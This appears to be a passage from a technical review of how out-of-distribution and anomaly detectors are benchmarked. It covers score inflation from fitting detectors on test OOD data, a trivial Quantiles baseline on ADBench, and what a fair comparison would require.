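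| What the fit uses | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One adjustable constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All features, linear | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, using all the features appears to add 9.8 points over the score that needs no fitting, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1 points.

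Lee and Kang attribute much of the inflation to class identity. Suppose a classifier is trained on cats, dogs and trucks. Images from one OOD dataset have distances of (1, 9, 9) to the three class means, and images from another have distances of (9, 9, 1). A detector fitted to the first dataset can learn to treat images near the cat mean as OOD, which doesn't help on the second. Sorting each image's distances first turns both lists into (1, 9, 9).

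In their main control, they make this comparison with real networks. The sorted and unsorted lists contain the same numbers and are used in the same kind of linear fit. On ImageNet, the average inflation was 3.1 points with sorted distances and 8.3 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 6.8 and 16.8. The unsorted list produced more inflation on all 17 networks.

A second control replaced the 13 summary measures, which also hide class identity, with 13 random projections of the features. Inflation rose from 1.9 to 10.9 points on ImageNet and from 4.8 to 20.4 on CIFAR-100, even though the number of fitted parameters stayed the same. Keeping the 13 measures but increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 added only 1.6 points. Ordinary overfitting therefore explains little of the effect.

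For a linear fit, they derive the gap as

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the step from the average in-distribution input to the average input of OOD dataset $t$, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between that step and the average step to the other OOD datasets. Lengths and angles use the Mahalanobis scale, and the gap is in standard deviations, not AUROC points. If all OOD datasets lie in the same direction, the gap is zero. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97.

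The finding doesn't affect scores that use no OOD data, such as the basic Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and invariant scores. It also doesn't affect scores that only tune a single constant on a separate OOD validation set, as MahaVar does. Lee and Kang measured practically no inflation in that case. Inflation is a risk for detectors that learn a direction in feature space, or a flexible combination of scores, from the same OOD data on which developers report results.

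Li and colleagues' oracle is such a fit. Some of its success may come from recognising ImageNet-OOD or another test set, so its results can overstate how well a general novelty score could do.

Even testing on a new OOD dataset doesn't rule out every shortcut. If all the OOD datasets differ from the in-distribution set in the same aspect of image processing, a detector can use that difference on each of them. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing* notes that the usual benchmark for object detectors takes its in-distribution and OOD images from different datasets.

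### Averages over unlike tasks

A detector can also rank well without finding some of the simplest anomalies. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues built a detector called Quantiles to show this in their position paper *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (July 2025). Its anomaly score is the share of an input's features that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On the ADBench datasets, Quantiles ranked second of five, behind a diffusion-based method and slightly ahead of a one-class SVM, Deep SVDD and another deep detector. The differences between Quantiles and the other four were not statistically significant.

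Quantiles gives the centre of a ring a score of zero because both of its coordinates are ordinary. It still ranks very well, which suggests that extreme values in single columns account for many of the anomalies in ADBench, or that successes on such tables offset failures on others. An average can't show which explanation is right. A detector that reaches 95% on one kind of anomaly and 65% on another has the same mean as one that reaches 80% on both, but a developer who faces only the first kind should choose the first detector.

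Röchner and colleagues propose comparing detectors within scenarios, which are groups of applications with the same requirements. A scenario would specify, among other things, the kind of anomaly, its frequency, the type of data and how serious misses are compared with false alarms. A hospital database could share a scenario with an astronomical survey but not with another medical dataset.

One objection is that researchers could invent a scenario in which their own method performs best. Röchner and colleagues answer that the application should determine the scenario and its measures, and that researchers can still report the common measures alongside. Their proposal would make comparisons more relevant, but it requires knowing in advance what kind of anomaly to expect, which may not be possible when a detector is meant to catch unforeseen ones.

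### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would specify which differences a detector should flag and which it should ignore, and include test inputs of both kinds. For a dog detector, the inputs to ignore would include rare breeds and dogs in unusual lighting. A test with only typical dogs and foreign objects can't show whether rare but valid inputs also get high novelty scores.

Each scoring rule would use the same features, taken from the same layers after identical preprocessing. Researchers would choose settings using in-distribution data alone, or an OOD dataset not used in any test. If any part of a detector learns from OOD data, they would hold out entire datasets, as Lee and Kang did. Where possible, the in-distribution and OOD images would come from the same cameras and go through the same processing, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a file's origin.

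The results would cover repeated runs and show each kind of novelty separately, with the rates of misses and false alarms at a threshold set on held-out normal data. The reference points would be a trivial detector, such as Quantiles, and a classifier trained with labelled OOD examples. If the trivial detector does as well as the others, the test can't show which of them is better. If even the labelled classifier does badly, the features may not contain the difference the detectors are supposed to find.
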